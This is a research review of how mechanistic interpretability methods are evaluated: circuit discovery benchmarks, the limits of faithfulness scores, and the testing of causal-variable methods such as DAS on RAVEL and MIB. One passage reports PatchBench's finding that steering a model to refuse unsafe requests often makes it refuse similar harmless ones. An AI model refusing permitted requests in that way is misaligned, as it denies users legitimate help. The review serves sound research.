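ACDC looks much better here than in the CircuitKIT tests, where it had to produce circuits of a fixed size. It also beats component-level subnetwork probing, whereas an earlier comparison on circuits found by hand showed no clear difference between the two. Some of that lead may come from the scoring, which counts every edge between the components a component-level method selects, whether or not the method would have chosen that edge. Gupta and colleagues found no significant difference between EAP-IG and ACDC on these tasks (p = 0.10, 16 models), but this doesn't establish that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC, as they conclude.

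EAP did worst, probably because of how the models were made. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in them, possibly because they had trained each model until it made no mistakes. EAP-IG seems to avoid this problem.

### MIB's known-circuit model

Mueller and colleagues followed the same recipe to train their own indirect-object model for MIB, with the same number of layers and heads. It took 70 hours on one H100 GPU. These are the AUROC scores over its edges:

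| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 |
| EAP with averages | 0.78 |
| EAP with optimal ablation | 0.77 |
| UGS (learned masks) | 0.74 |
| EAP with counterfactual values | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 |
| Attribution patching of components, integrated gradients | 0.62 |
| Random | 0.44 |
| Attribution patching of components | 0.30 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 |

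The methods rank differently here than on ordinary models. EAP-IG-inputs, which has the best average score on ordinary models, ties for sixth. EAP does slightly better with averages than with counterfactual values. The opposite is true on ordinary models, where the scoring itself uses counterfactual values. But these scores come from a single model, and the random baseline is 0.06 away from its expected value of 0.5, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

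Exact edge patching did worse than chance. Mueller and colleagues offer the same two explanations as for its weak results on Qwen, that it used fewer examples and tested edges one at a time. Neither accounts for a score this low. Noise from a small sample should pull the AUROC towards 0.5, not below it. EAP also scores edges one at a time, yet it reached 0.73 with the same kind of counterfactual values.

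The sign of the scores may partly explain exact patching's 0.28. Reversing the ranking would turn it into 0.72, about the same as EAP. Exact patching may therefore have separated right from wrong edges fairly well but put them in the wrong order, for example because many right edges lowered the logit difference and the ranking placed negative scores last. Ranking the edges again by absolute value would be enough to check this guess. Until someone does, the 0.28 is weak evidence against exact patching.

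### The realism objection

The main objection to all these tests is that a method may succeed on a small constructed model and fail on a real one. The people who built the models largely agree. Lindner and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever compile a full language model, and want researchers to treat tests on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". Gupta and colleagues say that their models are very small and run one algorithm each, while a language model uses the same components for many subtasks. They left out sparse autoencoders because the models have too few features for a meaningful test.

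They reply that failure is still informative, because a method that can't recover the circuit in a tiny model with a single task won't give faithful results on a state-of-the-art language model. This makes the tiny models useful for ruling methods out, and for catching mistakes in code before anyone runs it for weeks on Llama.

The reply is right about many failures but not all. Lindner and colleagues note that a method might rely on properties that real models have and compiled ones lack. This seems to be true of EAP, which came last on InterpBench, apparently because of unusually small gradients, but on ordinary models finds circuits that reproduce the behaviour far better than random circuits do. A failure therefore counts against a method only once researchers know its cause and have checked that the cause also exists in trained models.

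### Newer testbeds

Researchers have also trained language models to be easier to interpret, without choosing their algorithms in advance. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models whose training forces most weights to zero. On simple tasks, their circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with a similar pretraining loss. Deleting the parts in a circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. The paper also describes sparse models trained together with linear maps, called bridges, that translate between their activations and those of an existing ordinary model. The bridges could help researchers check whether a finding in the sparse model also holds in the ordinary one.

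These models learned their own mechanisms from text, which makes them more realistic than InterpBench's models in one important respect. But their mechanisms are not known in advance. The researchers found the circuits by pruning, which is itself a discovery method, so if another method found a different circuit, that one might be right. The circuits are small enough that a person can read through them and judge between the two results.

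*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests a procedure for explaining single weights on models including a sparse transformer trained on code, a matched sparse and dense pair trained on short stories, and Pythia-70m as an ordinary control. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in the sparse models had an explanation that held up, but this wasn't true of the dense models. The dense controls show that the procedure doesn't simply find an explanation for every weight.

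*AgenticInterpBench*, a dataset on Hugging Face, tests whether a language-model agent can explain a circuit that someone has already located. The agent has to give each component one of five functional labels, explain what it does, and describe the task as a whole. The dataset has 84 semi-synthetic circuits with 163 annotated components, and researchers have annotated a real model by hand for comparison.

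## Does a high faithfulness score show that the mechanism was found?

InterpBench's models come with a list of correct edges. For GPT-2 or Llama, researchers usually have only a faithfulness score. If a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour while activations everywhere else come from another prompt, they infer that the circuit is the mechanism the model uses.

A high score shows only that the circuit can produce an average logit difference similar to the model's under those conditions. To conclude that the circuit is the mechanism, a researcher has to assume that the result doesn't depend on those conditions, that the circuit matches the model on individual prompts as well as on average, and that no other circuit would do as well. They also have to assume that the circuit works the same way when the rest of the model runs normally. Several papers from 2026 test these assumptions.

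### The conditions of the test

In 2024, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders showed that a circuit's faithfulness score can change greatly depending on which values replace the activations outside the circuit and whether researchers replace whole components or single edges. Later work has measured how large both effects can be.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to search for circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a word from earlier in the prompt. Each prompt contained five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the correct next word was the target. The counterfactual prompt had random words in place of the repeated five. When edges outside the circuit carried values from the counterfactual prompt, the circuits in the four larger models gave the right answer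 on 88% to 96% of prompts on average. With average values instead, accuracy was 14% to 68%, depending on the model. With zeros, the accuracy of the circuits in the largest models fell to near chance.

The other choice is which connections the test keeps. Suppose a method selects one of the 409 edges that leave a first-layer head in GPT-2 small. Edge-level evaluation keeps that one edge and replaces the other 408. Source-level evaluation keeps all 409, so it tests a much larger circuit than the one the method selected.

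Bayat Makou and colleagues compared edge-level and source-level evaluation on what they call the universal core, the edges that ACDC selected under every condition they tried. The largest model answered 12% of prompts correctly when they kept only the core's edges, and about 97% when they kept every edge leaving the same components. In the smallest model the difference was 22 percentage points. The core is an incomplete circuit, and the difference is smaller for the largest model's complete circuits. Those already scored 88% at edge level, so source-level evaluation could add at most 12 points.

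MIB avoids this problem by running edge-level circuits with only the selected edges. The difference matters more when a researcher compares an edge-level circuit with a published list of heads, because the heads keep all their connections.

### Different circuits with the same behaviour

The copying experiment mainly tested whether different inputs lead to different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues drew all the words in a prompt from one of four frequency bands, ranging from rarer to very common words, or from a mixture. They made three samples of prompts for each of these five conditions and ran ACDC on each sample in each of the five models, which gave 75 circuits.

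Even within one frequency band, the circuits differed widely. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three searches. Yet a circuit from one sample worked almost exactly as well on prompts from another sample of the same band. Most circuits also worked on other bands, with an average accuracy of 86% in this model, compared with 88% on their own band. The main exception was circuits for common words, which were only 72% accurate on prompts with rarer words. The circuits for rarer words were larger, and they were 92% accurate on prompts with common words.

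If three circuits share about a quarter of their edges and perform equally well, a high score can't identify one of them as the mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues go further and conclude that the circuits all carry out the same computation. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the universal core lacked. As a control, the researchers trained small transformers to copy a word after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. Their procedure detected that these models used different components for the two rules, so it can detect separate mechanisms when they exist.

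In one test, they report that adding one band's specific edges to the core helps on other bands almost as much as on that band. But in every model the improvement equals the entire gap between the core and the complete circuit, although they also find that edges unique to one band contribute almost nothing. They therefore probably added all of the circuit's edges outside the core. If so, the test compares complete circuits, which still supports the conclusion but provides little evidence about the band-specific edges.

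Most of the evidence comes from a single copying task, with a smaller replication on subject-verb agreement. It also concerns edges between whole components, and two circuits with the same edges could still differ in what they do at particular words or in which features they use inside a component.

### Does the circuit make the model's mistakes?

A circuit can match the model's average while disagreeing with it on particular prompts. When GPT-2 small has to choose between the two names in an indirect-object sentence, it picks the wrong one only 0.9% of the time, so its errors barely affect the average logit difference. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, scored those errors separately. They took all 884 errors from 100,000 test prompts, added 10,000 prompts that the model got right, and counted how often each circuit chose the same name as the model. The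 table gives the results with replacement values from prompts that contain three different names:

| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness | Same answer when the model is right | Same answer when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit of Wang and colleagues | 26 heads | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 0.887 | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.905 | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| Edge pruning | 256–268 edges | 1.002 | 93.7% | 17.6% |

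The circuit found by edge pruning has an almost perfect faithfulness score but reproduces the fewest of the model's errors. Since there are only two names, a circuit that fails to reproduce an error gives the right answer, and random guessing would reproduce half of the errors. Three of the four circuits therefore give the right answer on most of the prompts where the model they are supposed to explain gives the wrong one. With averages as replacement values, each of the four circuits agreed with the model on at least 97% of its right answers but on only 11% to 42% of its errors.

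Circuits might reproduce errors less often because the model only slightly prefers its wrong answer, so a small change in the logits reverses it. To test this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a right answer for which the model's preference was about equally strong. On the indirect-object task, every circuit still reproduced right answers more often than errors, regardless of the replacement values used.

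The results on MIB's own tasks are more mixed. For ARC Challenge in Gemma, the EAP-IG circuits scored very well, with a CPR of 1.00 and a CMD of 0.05. Yet the circuit with 1% of the edges reproduced 80.3% of the model's right answers and only 54.4% of its wrong ones. A shortage of errors in the discovery prompts can't explain this gap, because the model got 38% of those prompts wrong. In Llama on the same task, the gap arises because the model chose its wrong answers by smaller margins. A circuit with 2% of the edges reproduced 80.0% of all right answers and 54.9% of wrong ones, but only 46.7% of the right answers with similarly small margins. In Gemma on ARC Easy, circuits with 5% to 20% of the edges still had a gap of 15 to 21 points after right and wrong answers were matched by margin.

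Some of the model's errors that the circuit fails to reproduce come from heads it leaves out. Zhang and colleagues added 63 head outputs at particular token positions to Wang and colleagues' circuit and tested it on 26,000 new prompts. The expanded circuit reproduced 75% of the model's 225 errors, up from 14%, while its agreement with the model on right answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. With random additions of the same kind, the circuit reproduced at most 41% of the errors.

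Many of the recovered errors depended on the object in the sentence. Replacing what the added heads had read from a word such as "bone" with what they would read from "snack" switched the circuit back to the right name on 107 of 137 prompts. The original circuit explains the choice of name by which name is repeated, and omits the object's influence.

### Choosing between two circuits of equal size

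Researchers also use faithfulness to choose among candidate circuits. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), much the same group of researchers, tested whether this selects the better circuit. On 100 prompts, they used the KL divergence to measure how closely each circuit's output distribution matched the model's. On another 100 prompts, they counted how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model or, for a task comparing years, how often it gave a valid answer. Faithfulness misranks two circuits of equal size if the one with the closer output distribution has the lower count.

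They used four tasks with published circuits in small language models and ten InterpBench models. In one experiment they started from the known or published circuit and replaced between one component and 75% of the components with others from outside it. Their counts give these rates over about 206,500 pairs of edited circuits:

| Replacement values in the faithfulness score | Pairs misranked | Pairs misranked with a loss of at least 5 points |
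|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Averages | 8.3% | 3.1% |
| Zeros | 33.0% | 22.7% |

With counterfactual values, which MIB uses, faithfulness rarely led to a serious mistake. The other two rows are harder to interpret, because the researchers always used counterfactual values when they counted matching answers. A high rate for zeros shows that zeros and counterfactual values favour different circuits, but it doesn't show which of them favours the right one. Zeros are also a poor choice for InterpBench's models, because spare components may contribute a constant.

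Mistakes were more common among circuits found by discovery methods. Geng and colleagues ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and edge-level subnetwork probing 30 times each on every task. On the four tasks with published circuits, ranking by faithfulness with counterfactual values put between 13.2% (subnetwork probing) and 24.4% (EAP-IG) of pairs in the wrong order. But the average loss was only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points, or one or two prompts out of 100. Many of these pairs are nearly tied, so a different sample of prompts could reverse their order.

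They attribute the mistakes to changes in the inputs to the circuit's own components, caused by replacing the rest of the model. One circuit may work better than another with these unusual inputs without being closer to what the model normally does. To test this, they selected 100 pairs that were misranked on both sets of prompts and restored some of the replaced signals to their normal values. In 96 of the pairs, restoring the same signals corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts.

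This is weaker evidence for the explanation than it seems from the number. The researchers tried up to 50 sets of signals per pair, and some pairs differed by as little as half a point, so a few of the reversals could be due to the search. The natural comparison is with how often the same search can overturn a correct ranking. Geng and colleagues also point out that a restored signal may carry information that the circuit couldn't have computed itself.

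### Components that take over from one another

Faithfulness can be perfect for a circuit that the intact model doesn't use. Suppose head A raises the logit of "Mary" by 3, and head B does nothing as long as A works but raises it by 3 if A fails. The counterfactual prompt replaces the giver with a third name, so neither head favours Mary there, and the logit difference is 0. With these invented numbers, different tests give these results:

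| Test on the base prompt | Logit difference | Effect of the patch |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 3 | – |
| Patch A | 3, because B takes over | 0 |
| Patch B | 3, because A still works | 0 |
| Patch both | 0 | 1 |
| Patch A and hold B at its normal value | 0 | 1 |

Patching one head at a time makes both heads look unimportant. Patching both shows that the model needs at least one of them, and only the last test shows that it normally uses A. Patching A alone is also the faithfulness test for a circuit that contains only B. That circuit gets a perfect score of 1, even though B is inactive in the intact model.

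The backup name movers in GPT-2 small behave much like B. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare this to a standard example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. Her throw broke the bottle, even though Billy's rock would have broken it if she hadn't thrown. Holding B at its normal value corresponds to assuming that Billy's rock never hits.

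They propose two measures to report beside faithfulness. The *kill* score replaces the circuit itself and leaves the rest of the model to run normally:

kill(*C*) = (*m*(*N*) − *m*(*N* ∖ *C*)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅))

Here *m*(*N* ∖ *C*) is the logit difference when only the circuit's components carry counterfactual activations. In the example, the circuit of A and B has a kill score of 1, while either head alone scores 0. The score therefore correctly rejects B alone, but it would also reject A alone, the head the model normally uses.

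A high kill score can also come from damage to components that the model uses for every task. The *net* score therefore subtracts the average damage to other tasks from the kill score. If patching a circuit for indirect objects removes 80% of the behaviour on that task, 30% on addition and 10% on subject-verb agreement, its net score is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. On Qwen3-1.7B, EAP-IG matched the strongest methods' kill scores on four of five tasks, but its net score was negative on three, because it often ranked the same heads highest whatever the task.

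On MIB, the better method depends on the score used. Across 12 model-task combinations, JuntaLearner, from Vaidyanathan and colleagues, had a much better average CMD than Matryoshka Attribution (about 0.24 against 0.92) and higher kill and net scores. Matryoshka Attribution had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits scored higher than the full model, and it also did better on the circuit recognition score for faithfulness. Each method did well on the kind of test it was trained for. Matryoshka Attribution learns which components to keep while patching the rest, as the faithfulness test does, whereas JuntaLearner learns which components to patch, as the kill test does. The kill and net scores covered only attention heads and used as few as 17 pairs of prompts on some tasks.

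Backup components may also matter less in practice than the GPT-2 example suggests. In the paper's main experiments, which covered 15 combinations of model and task, JuntaLearner with one fixed setting per model scored barely higher than exact patching of single heads. Its average kill score was 0.65 against 0.64, its net score was 0.48 against 0.47, and both methods had a faithfulness score of 0.59. Holding all the eligible downstream heads at their normal values lowered all three scores on GPT-2 and Llama. JuntaLearner had a clearer advantage in speed on Llama, where it took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task and exact patching took 97.

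### The case for faithfulness as a relative measure

A benchmark needs a score that compares methods fairly, even if the score can't identify the true mechanism, and MIB gives every method the same prompts, counterfactuals, size limits and replacement values. On this view, a CMD of 0.02 shows that, under these conditions, the method found circuits closer to the model's behaviour than a method with a CMD of 0.10 did, but it isn't evidence that a circuit is the mechanism.

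This answers the objection that scores change with the replacement values or the type of edge evaluation, as long as nobody compares scores from different set-ups. It also answers much of the objection about misranking, since serious mistakes were rare with counterfactual values. A small lead in score is less reliable, because faithfulness often misranked circuits that were nearly equal.

Testing every method under the same conditions doesn't help when they can all exploit the same weakness in the score. If averaging hides the model's errors, a method can rank first with circuits that never reproduce them. If a backup head can replace the head the model normally uses, circuits containing either one score equally well as explanations.

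The ranking of methods also may not hold under other conditions. EAP-IG is among the best methods on MIB, and Geng and colleagues found that its circuits for indirect objects agreed with GPT-2 on 98% of prompts, compared with 95% for ACDC's circuits of the same size. Bayat Makou and colleagues found the opposite on the copying task in Pythia. In the largest model, EAP-IG's circuits gave the right answer on 2% of prompts, compared with 88% for ACDC's circuits with the same number of edges. With five times as many edges, EAP-IG's circuits reached 60%.

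### What to report besides one score

The results that a benchmark user should add depend on what they want to claim:

| Claim | Result to report with the faithfulness score |
|---|---|
| These edges are enough to produce the behaviour | The score with only the selected edges kept, the circuit's size, and the replacement values, preferably with a second kind for comparison |
| The circuit explains what the model does, including its mistakes | Agreement with the model's answers, separately for prompts it gets right and wrong, and the number of each |
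| The model depends on this circuit | The loss when the circuit itself is patched |
| The circuit is specific to this task | The damage to other tasks from the same patch |
| This is the circuit for the task | The overlap between circuits from repeated searches, and how well each works on the other samples |
| One method is better than another | Both methods' scores on the same prompts, and their spread over repeated runs |

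Measuring agreement with the model's answers takes almost no extra computation, because the faithfulness test already produces the necessary logits. The measure is uninformative when the model makes very few errors, so Zhang and colleagues left out MIB's addition and synthetic multiple-choice tasks, where the model made seven and five errors, respectively, in the public test sets. The kill score requires one more run per circuit and prompt.

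The experiments on Pythia took about 736 GPU-hours, most of them spent on repeated searches. But with only three searches, a researcher can keep just the edges that appear in most of them, which raised the accuracy of the Pythia circuits by about 5 percentage points.

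## How are methods tested that claim to find a concept in the activations?

A circuit shows which components take part in a behaviour, but not what information they pass on. A researcher may also want to claim, for example, that one layer's activation contains the carried digit of an addition, or the continent that a city belongs to. Researchers call such a quantity a causal variable if it is a step in an algorithm that they think the model follows. MIB has a second track for methods that look for causal variables. It tests each method by patching only the part of an activation that the method picks out.

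### The carried digit

Mueller and colleagues wrote down the standard school algorithm for adding two-digit numbers. The ones digits determine the last digit of the answer and the carry, which is 1 if the ones digits add up to 10 or more and 0 otherwise. The tens digits and the carry determine the remaining digits of the answer. In 17 + 25, the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. In 30 + 47, the carry is 0.

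Someone who follows this algorithm for 17 + 25 but sets the carry to 0 gets 32. To test whether a language model works the same way, a researcher runs it on both prompts, copies the part of the activation that supposedly holds the carry from the 30 + 47 run into the 17 + 25 run, and reads the answer. The answer gives a clue to what the patch copied:

| What the patch copied from 30 + 47 | Answer to 17 + 25 |
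|---|---|
| Nothing that matters | 42 |
| The carry, 0 | 32 |
| The tens digit of the answer, 7 | 72 |
| The whole answer | 77 |

Neither prompt normally leads to 32, so that answer is fairly specific evidence for a carry. Activation patching is also called interchange intervention, and interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of prompt pairs for which the patched model gives the answer that the altered algorithm predicts. MIB leaves out pairs if the unpatched model gets either prompt wrong.

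A patch with no effect would have an accuracy of about 50% on random pairs of additions, because the two additions have the same carry about half the time and the predicted answer then doesn't change. MIB therefore adds an equal number of pairs that always differ in the carry. A patch with no effect fails on all of these, so its overall accuracy drops to about 25%.

### Learning a direction or choosing from a list

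A variable may not be stored in any single number of an activation, so methods use a featurizer, a function that rewrites the activation in new coordinates and can convert it back. The researcher rewrites the activations from two inputs this way, replaces the coordinates that supposedly hold the variable in one with those from the other, converts the result back and runs the model's later layers on it.

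Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues developed, learns the coordinates. In the simplest case it learns one direction *d* of length 1. If *b* and *c* are the activations on the base and counterfactual prompts, then

patched activation = *b* + (*d* · (*c* − *b*)) *d*

In an invented example where activations have only two numbers, the base activation is *b* = (2, 1), the counterfactual activation is *c* = (9, 2) and the direction is *d* = (0.6, 0.8). The difference *c* − *b* is (7, 1), and its component along *d* is 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 1 = 5. The patched activation is therefore (2, 1) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5, 5). Its component along *d* is now the counterfactual value, 7, and its component at right angles to *d* is still the base value, 1.

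DAS starts from random directions. For each training pair, it patches the model and computes the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the answer that the algorithm predicts. Gradient descent then adjusts the directions, while the model's weights stay fixed. The researcher chooses how many directions to learn. Mueller and colleagues used 16 for the carry. For facts about cities, they used an eighth as many directions as the residual stream has dimensions, which is 512 in Llama-3.1 8B.

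Masking selects from coordinates that already exist. It works like the learned masks of the circuit track, except that each adjustable weight belongs to a coordinate instead of an edge. MIB applies masks to three kinds of coordinates:

- the plain dimensions of the activation, which the paper also calls neurons
- principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most
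- the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary

SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly, so a patch could change the model's answer through reconstruction error alone. To prevent this, Mueller and colleagues add back the base activation's reconstruction error.

Both approaches use the algorithm's answers in training, but only DAS uses them to create directions. Mueller and colleagues therefore treat DAS as a target for methods that find their features without using those answers.

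### Changing the continent but not the language

A patch can change the answer for a trivial reason. If a researcher copies the whole activation for "Tokyo" into a prompt about Paris, the model may well output Asia as the city's continent, but it may also output Japanese as the language spoken there. The patch has replaced the city, so the experiment doesn't show where the model stores the continent.

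*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a dataset that penalises methods for changing other attributes of an entity along with the intended one. It lists the country, language, continent, timezone, latitude and longitude of 3,552 cities, and also covers Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Some prompts ask for an attribute ("Paris is in the continent of"), and others, taken from Wikipedia, only mention the city.

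RAVEL's scoring has two parts. *Cause* is how often the target attribute changes to the counterfactual city's value, and *Iso* is how often the other attributes keep their values. The Disentangle score is their average:

Disentangle = ½ (Cause + Iso)

A patch on the continent that succeeds 80% of the time and leaves the other attributes alone 60% of the time scores 70%, the average of the two. Huang and colleagues tested eight methods on Llama2-7B, with one test on new entities and another on new prompt templates. The multi-task versions of masking and DAS are also trained to leave the other attributes alone (the Iso requirement).

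| Method | New entities | New templates |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Masking of plain dimensions | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Multi-task masking | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

By the formula, a patch with no effect scores about 50%, because its Cause is close to 0 and its Iso close to 100%. Principal components and SAE features therefore scored worse than a patch with no effect, and even the best method scored only 10 to 16 points better. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to SAEs, because Huang and colleagues chose the principal components and SAE features with a linear classifier, whereas DAS and masking could learn from the effects of patches.

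When DAS was trained to find a city's continent, patching its subspace also changed the model's answer about the city's timezone 62% of the time. Multi-task DAS, which adds Iso to the training, mostly avoided such side effects, but it couldn't separate country from language or latitude from longitude. The other supervised methods had trouble with the same pairs.

Low Iso scores may reflect the model rather than the methods. If Llama derives a city's language from its country, even a perfect patch of the country will change the language, and the Iso score will count this as an error. Huang and colleagues accept that some attributes may be inseparable in the model and regard that as a finding about how it organises knowledge.

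Safety researchers have a similar concern about side effects. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) uses "activation patching" in a different sense, to mean steering a model's activations so that it refuses requests it had answered unsafely. The paper tests whether this also makes the model refuse harmless requests that resemble the original ones, and finds that it often does, even when scores on a general knowledge test hardly change.

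### MIB's results

MIB reuses RAVEL's questions about the country, continent and language of a city, and adds variables for its other tasks. For multiple choice, the hypothesis is that the model first finds the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. Suppose the base question labels its options A to D and the fourth is right, while the counterfactual question labels them K to N and the second is right. Patching the position from the counterfactual into the base question should give "B", the letter of the base question's second option, while patching the letter should give "L".

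For each layer, Mueller and colleagues tried a few token positions and kept the best. The table shows their accuracies for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

| Variable | DAS | Plain dimensions, masked | Principal components, masked | SAE features, masked | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice: position | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
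| Multiple choice: letter | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| ARC Easy: position | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| ARC Easy: letter | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 84 (100) | 74 (94) | 68 (100) |
| Addition: carry | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
| City: continent | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| City: country | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
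| City: language | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |

The perfect scores for the letter mean little, because the final token's activation after the last layer determines the model's answer, and copying all of it necessarily copies the letter. The position is a better test, and DAS scores well above copying the whole activation on it. On cities, half the prompts ask for the patched attribute and half for another one, so a patch with no effect again scores about 50%. The mean of 58 for the country is only slightly above that.

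DAS had the highest mean accuracy for every variable in every model, except for the carry in Gemma. SAE features had a lower mean accuracy than plain dimensions in all 16 combinations of model and variable for which Mueller and colleagues report both. In the best layer, SAE features scored higher in three combinations, by one point each. This is stronger evidence than RAVEL's, because the same masking procedure chose both kinds of features, and the SAEs were public ones that other researchers had trained for general use. But it covers only variables that researchers had named in advance, and SAEs have other uses, which are tested separately.

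#### Why the carry may not be there

The methods did worst on addition. Gemma's results were at chance, perhaps because its tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, while Llama's keeps a two-digit number as one token. Results seemed better for Llama, whose middle layers showed clear signs of a carry on the pairs that always differ in the carry.

One of those pairs shows why this signal is doubtful. The base is 17 + 75 = 92 and the counterfactual is 11 + 71 = 82. Setting the carry to 0 should change 92 to 82, but so would copying the tens digit of the counterfactual's answer. Mueller and colleagues think the methods probably found the tens digit instead of the carry. On random pairs, where the two explanations predict different answers, the methods failed completely. So Llama may not represent the carry separately, or it may encode the carry in a form that these featurizers can't isolate.

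#### Two signals in four heads

For indirect objects, MIB looks at the four S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues had found that these heads pass on two signals, one for the position of the repeated name and one for the name itself. Mueller and colleagues fitted a formula to the effects of patching all four heads:

logit difference = 0.048 + 2.005 × position signal + 0.768 × name signal

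Each signal is normally 1, or −1 if the patch reverses it. The formula predicts a logit difference of 2.82 with no patch, 1.29 if the patch reverses only the name signal, and −1.19 if it reverses only the position signal.

A method has to find features that carry the position signal without the name signal, or the reverse. The method's score is the mean squared error between the formula's predictions and the model's logit differences. DAS had errors of 2.20 for position and 2.08 for the name, compared with 2.45 and 2.82 when researchers assigned whole attention heads to each signal. DAS did better on both, but its typical error is still about 1.4 to 1.5 logits, nearly as much as the 1.54 by which reversing the name signal should change the logit difference.

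### Non-linear methods in the 2025 competition

Only one team, Hirlimann and colleagues, entered this track of the BlackboxNLP shared task. Both of their methods extend DAS. The "non-linear" one passes the features through a small MLP during training, which can combine them in ways a rotation can't. The "orthogonal" one leaves out the MLP and applies only a tanh function, which squeezes each value into the range from −1 to 1.

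Arad and colleagues report large gains on cities. These are mean accuracies in Llama-3.1:

| Variable | DAS | Orthogonal | Non-linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 75 | 84 | 83 |
| Country | 58 | 70 | 70 |
| Language | 63 | 72 | 72 |
| Carry | 54 | 53 | – |

On multiple choice, the gains were at most four points. The orthogonal method did no better than DAS on the carry, so this result doesn't support the idea that a tanh is enough to reveal the carry. The DAS scores match those in the original MIB paper exactly, so the entries and the baseline may have used different test sets, as in the circuit track. But with 1,000 test prompts, chance alone is unlikely to explain gaps of 8 to 12 points.

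The simpler method did as well as the one with the MLP, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on the MLP's extra flexibility. The MLP operates only during training, so it may just help DAS find better linear directions. Arad and colleagues still want further controls to rule out that the featurizer itself learned the variable instead of finding it in the model.

### Directions that use a dormant pathway

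*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2023) shows that patching a direction can have exactly the predicted effect even though the network doesn't use that direction. Its example is a network with three hidden units. In a version with simple numbers, the first unit equals the input *x*, the second is always 0 and the third equals *x*. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it equals *x* and comes entirely from the third unit.

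The table shows what happens when a researcher patches values from a run on *x* = 3 into a run on *x* = 1:

| Patch | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Third unit | 1, 0, 3 | 3 |
| First unit | 3, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Second unit | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| First and second units together | 3, 0, 1 | 1 |
| The direction halfway between the first and second units | 2, 1, 1 | 3 |

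The last patch changes the output to 3, as patching the place where the network stores *x* would. But the first unit isn't connected to the output, and the second never varies. The patch takes the difference in the first unit's value between the inputs and moves part of it into the second unit, which activates a pathway that is inactive on every real input. DAS searches for any direction that produces the right answer, so it could easily find one like this.

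Makelov and colleagues propose two checks. Both split the direction into a part that affects the later computation and a part that doesn't. In the example, the part with an effect is the second unit, and the other part is the first unit.

1. Patch only the part that affects the later computation. If the effect disappears, as it does here, the pathway is probably dormant. If the effect stays about the same, that is evidence against an illusion.
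2. Compare how much each part varies across real inputs. A part that hardly varies can't carry much information in normal use.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) describes the wider puzzle of why a learned part of an activation often changes the output more than the whole activation does. Makelov and colleagues attribute one such case to a dormant pathway, but Tanyel and Ayvaz note that Wu and colleagues dispute this explanation in a 2024 reply. Geiger, who helped develop DAS, co-wrote both the critique by Makelov and colleagues and the reply.

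#### When a part has more effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz give a more general explanation that doesn't require a dormant pathway. If a researcher splits an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts change the output in the opposite direction. In the tiny network, patching the first two units together doesn't change the output, but patching only the halfway direction raises it by 2. Patching the rest of those two units' activation must therefore lower it by 2.

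DAS tends to select such parts because of its training objective. The cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the counterfactual answer becomes more likely, even after the patch has moved the output further than replacing the entire prompt would. On a sentiment task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching a direction that DAS had learned in the activations just before the output moved the logit difference three times as far as replacing the prompt did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the prompt, the patch's effect came close to that target across fourteen models, so the excess came mostly from the objective.

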